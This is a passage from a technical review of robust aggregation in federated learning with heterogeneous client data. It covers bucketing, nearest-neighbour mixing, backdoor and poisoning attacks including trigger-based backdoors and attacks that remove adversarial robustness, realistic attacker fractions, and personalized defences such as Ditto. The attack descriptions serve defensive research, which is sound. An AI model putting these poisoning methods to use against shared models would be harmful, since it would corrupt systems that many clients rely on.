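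Bucketing updates in pairs raised accuracy on the non-IID digits. Without attackers, the median went from 80.4% to 95.6% and Krum from 89.9% to 93.3%. Under the copying attack, the median rose from 64.3% to 78.6% and the geometric median from 78.9% to 91.2%, but Krum only reached 53.2%. Centred clipping did well with or without bucketing, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use. However, it requires choosing a distance beyond which to shorten updates, and the right distance depends on how much honest clients differ.

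Bucketing averages updates in small random groups, so one malicious update can contaminate a whole group. If 10 of 50 clients are malicious and each lands in a different pair, 10 of the 25 pairs are contaminated, which doubles the malicious share from 20% to 40%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing cannot guarantee less heterogeneity in any given round. An unlucky shuffle may leave the differences as large as before, and attacks are most likely to succeed in those rounds.

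*Fixing by Mixing* instead proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. With one possible attacker, each 0 in the example becomes 2.5 and each 10 becomes 5, so the median is 2.5. This is further from the true mean than bucketing gets on average, but it doesn't depend on chance. In the paper's experiments, nearest-neighbour mixing estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing throughout training.

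Sturluson and colleagues compare clients' outputs instead of their parameters. The server runs every client's model on a set of unlabelled images and gives more weight to clients whose outputs often fall in the middle. It then trains the averaged model to match the median outputs. In the test where the median rule got 90% of digits wrong, this method got 13% wrong. However, the server needs suitable unlabelled data.

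### Heterogeneity and backdoors

A backdoor is harder to notice than a loss of overall accuracy because the model's accuracy stays high on inputs without the trigger. In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) tested whether heterogeneity helps or hinders backdoor attacks, using handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and tweets classified by sentiment. They varied the maximum number of classes per client and measured how often the trigger worked.

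Heterogeneity at first seemed to protect the model. As clients' data became more different, the attack's typical success rate fell, though it also varied more between runs. Zawad and colleagues suggest that clients with skewed data learn distinctive features so pronounced that they drown out the trigger.

The protection disappeared when the researchers adapted the attack. They report that changing when the poisoning happens during local training, or bringing the malicious clients' data closer to the overall mix, made backdoors much more effective. Heterogeneity also weakened defences that look for clients with unusually skewed features, because honest clients with few classes have skewed features too.

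The apparent protection therefore came from one fixed attack working poorly under heterogeneity, and attackers can change their methods. Half of the clients in each round were malicious in the experiments on varying heterogeneity, so the success rates are a poor guide to realistic attacks. The protection also appeared mostly at levels of skew that real data may not reach. On Zawad and colleagues' scale from 0 (clients may hold every class) to 1 (one class each), the natural division of the handwriting data scored 0.2 and that of the tweets scored 0.

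Methods that reduce client drift can also help an attacker. In *HYDRA-FL*, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024) studied FedNTD and MOON, which both add a penalty that keeps each client's outputs or internal features close to the global model's. At α = 0.1, a stronger penalty raised accuracy when all clients were honest and lowered it when some sent false updates. Under attack, MOON did worse than FedAvg at every level of skew they tried, and FedNTD did worse at all but one.

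This makes sense because the penalty pulls honest clients towards whatever global model the server sends, and after a successful attack that model is damaged. Khan and colleagues argue that any method that aligns clients with the server has this weakness. If so, it would also affect FedProx and the global guide in DBFAT. But their experiments cover only two methods, and their formal argument assumes that a stronger penalty raises the loss under attack. They propose weakening the penalty on the final layer and adding one on an earlier layer, and report better accuracy under attack with little change without an attack.

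### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) proved a direct link between altered inputs and poisoned training in *Attack of the Tails*. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with ReLU activations, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. It requires every layer's weight matrix to have a norm of at most 1.

Take a set of ordinary examples and a set of m rare inputs, each with a wrong label that the attacker wants. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

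- A change of length less than ε to each rare input would make the network give the attacker's label. In other words, adversarial examples exist for these inputs.
- At some layer, the network's internal signals for all the ordinary and rare examples are linearly independent, so no example's signals are a weighted sum of the others'.

Then there is a change to that layer's weights that makes the network give the attacker's label for every rare input, without any alteration to the input, and leaves its answers on the ordinary examples as they were. The size of this change is at most

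ε√m / ρ

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of signals, which is close to zero if the signals are nearly dependent. For example, with ε = 0.5, 100 rare inputs and ρ = 10, the change has a size of at most 0.5.

In the proof, each example gives an equation that the layer's new weights must satisfy. An ordinary example must produce the same signal as before, and a rare input must produce the signal that its altered version used to produce. Independent equations of this kind always have a solution, and small alterations require only small changes to the weights.

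Under these conditions, ruling out backdoors is therefore at least as hard as ruling out adversarial examples, and a model without adversarial examples could still have a backdoor. The condition of independent signals is demanding, because it requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples, or 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set. The theorem also doesn't involve heterogeneity, and it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a malicious client can produce them through averaging.

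In experiments with heterogeneous client data, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by rare but natural inputs, such as photographs of one airline's planes, which the poisoned model classified as trucks. These backdoors worked on several tasks when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious, and attackers who could send any update got past every defence tested, including Krum. The attacks weakened when honest clients had correctly labelled photographs of the same planes, because training on those photographs partly erased the backdoor.

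Krum tends to reject those honest clients. In one test, ten honest clients had correctly labelled photographs of the airline's planes, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. In another, all clients had similar CIFAR-10 data, but one honest client also had 588 photographs of a different airline's planes. Krum kept out the attacker, which could only change its training data in this test, but it also rejected the honest client, and the global model did badly on that client's photographs. A defence can therefore remove the clients whose data would have protected the model, and also leave those clients with a worse model.

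### Attacks on adversarial training

False updates can also remove a model's robustness to altered inputs with little effect on its clean accuracy. Zizzo and colleagues tested this on MNIST with federated adversarial training and trimmed-mean aggregation. When 24 of the 51 clients were malicious and kept their updates within the normal spread of honest ones, robust accuracy fell from 92.82% to 46.20%, but clean accuracy only from 99.0% to 94.0%. The 46.20% was the peak during training, and robust accuracy soon dropped further.

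Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum with a trimmed mean, kept robust accuracy at 79%, but it can withstand only 12 malicious clients out of 51, so it faced a weaker attack. Against Krum, the attackers produced a model that appeared 82% accurate under PGD but was only 0.3% accurate under a modified attack. A developer who tested only with standard PGD would have missed this weakness.

The clients in these experiments held equal, random shares of the data, so the results do not show that heterogeneity helps the attacker. It plausibly would, because a malicious update is harder to detect when honest updates vary more, and adversarial training already pushes clients' models further apart. The experiments do not measure the size of this effect, and they test an extreme case in which nearly half of all clients are malicious.

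### How many malicious clients to expect

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that researchers routinely assume far too many attackers. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Anyone with that much access could make more money from stolen passwords or bank fraud than by attacking the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for clients with poisoned data, and 0.01% for clients that send false updates, since sending false updates requires breaking into the device.

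At these levels, attacks on overall accuracy reduced it by less than one percentage point in their experiments with 1,000 to 34,000 clients when the server used any of three robust rules. Norm-bounding, the simplest of the three, shortens any update above a set length and then averages as usual. It protected the model about as well as the more elaborate rules. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data without attackers, it did not reduce accuracy, while Krum reduced it from 86.6% to 46.9%.

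They also conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but the evidence for this is weaker. They report the loss from false updates on handwritten characters as ten points in their introduction but about two points in their results. They also score each model by its highest accuracy during training, so a model that later collapses can still score well.

Larger rounds are more likely to include an attacker. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and each round has 50 clients, as in their larger rounds, only one round in 200 includes an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that real systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round, in which case about 39% of rounds would include one. A server that uses plain averaging should therefore at least limit the length of updates.

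The case for low risk is strongest for large phone networks. It is weaker for a group of 20 hospitals, where a single compromised member is 5% of the federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that false updates are unlikely in such groups because hospitals and banks sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, but they did not test this judgement about behaviour. They also left out backdoors, which can succeed without lowering overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues' experiments used 0.5% to 1% malicious clients, which is still at least five times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for poisoned data.

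Later work has not settled how much these threats matter in practice. Raj P V and colleagues observed in 2026 that researchers still use different datasets, data splits, attacks and measures, which makes it hard to judge how relevant a defence is to real systems. For a keyboard app, existing evidence supports a simple cap on the length of updates. The theoretical limits matter more for small federations, such as groups of hospitals, where one client has a large influence and an honest client's data may be unusual.

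### Letting clients keep partly separate models

The limit on robust aggregation applies to a single model that has to serve all honest clients. Clients that keep partly separate models can depend less on what others send. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, train a global model w in the usual way and let each client k also train a personal model vₖ that minimises

Fₖ(vₖ) + (λ/2)‖vₖ − w‖²

The penalty resembles FedProx's, but FedProx uses it to train one shared model. In Ditto, clients keep their personal models and send the server only their updates to the global model. With λ = 0, each client trains its personal model independently. As λ grows, the personal models approach the global model.

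Client 1 from the earlier two-client example has the loss v²/2, so its personal model is λw/(1 + λ). Suppose attackers have moved the global model to w = 10, where the client's loss would be 50. With λ = 1, its personal model is at 5 and has a loss of 12.5. With λ = 0.1, the personal model is at 0.9 and the loss is 0.4. In this example, the client would do best to ignore the others, because its own loss is exact. Real clients have limited data, so with a small λ they also learn less from other clients.

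Li and colleagues tested Ditto against false labels, random updates and oversized updates. Averaged over all datasets and attacks, it was about six percentage points more accurate on honest clients than the strongest robust alternative. It also reduced the variance in accuracy between clients by about 10% compared with methods designed for fairness. Li and colleagues argue that heterogeneity makes fairness and robustness conflict in a single shared model, because fair methods give more weight to unusual clients and robust methods give them less.

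Shejwalkar and colleagues object that personal training cannot help clients if the global model is badly damaged, and that these methods therefore still need a robust rule at the server. Ditto can use such a rule because its global model may come from any federated algorithm. Lowering λ also helps, but a client with few examples cannot lower it far without losing accuracy.

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, divide the model itself. All clients share the layers that turn an input into features, called the representation, and each client has its own final layer. A round works as follows:

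1. The server sends out the shared representation.
2. Each client fits its final layer to its own data.
3. It computes how the representation should change, using a separate batch of its data, and sends the server only this update, smoothed over recent rounds.
4. The server combines the updates with a robust rule.

Two hospitals may need the same features of a scan but draw different conclusions from them, perhaps because their patients differ. If they share the whole model, their gradients conflict even at the parameters that best fit both. If each has its own final layer, both can fit their data with the same representation, and their updates to it will differ only by noise. This makes malicious updates easier to distinguish from honest ones.

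Toso and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared gradient for the representation that has no permanent term for differences between clients. Two of its three terms shrink as training continues. The third does not, and is proportional to

κσ² [ d_rep/(τH) + d_head/τ ]

Here κ grows with the malicious share, σ² measures the noise in the labels, H is the number of honest clients, and τ is the number of examples each client uses per batch. d_rep and d_head measure the sizes of the representation and a final layer. Adding clients reduces the first part of the bracket but not the second, which falls only if each client has more data. Going from 50 to 500 examples per client cuts the whole term by a factor of ten.

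This result doesn't contradict the earlier limit, because it changes the task and adds strong assumptions. The analysis assumes that one representation suits every honest client, that each client fits its final layer exactly, and that clients get fresh data in every round. It also requires that the share of malicious clients be small enough and that each client have enough data. If two hospitals' scanners differ so much that they need different features, their updates to the representation will still conflict. The method seems better suited to clients that label similar inputs differently than to those with very different cameras or scanners.

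Both approaches help clients that have their own data. In Ditto, a new client without data has nothing to pull its personal model away from the global one, so it inherits any damage attackers have done and would start at w = 10 in the example above. With Toso and colleagues' method, a new client receives a representation but no final layer, so it cannot make predictions until it has labelled examples to fit one. It could use an average of other clients' final layers, but that would again mean compromising between different clients and filtering out malicious ones. A new phone soon collects labelled examples as its owner types, but a new hospital may need doctors to label scans first.
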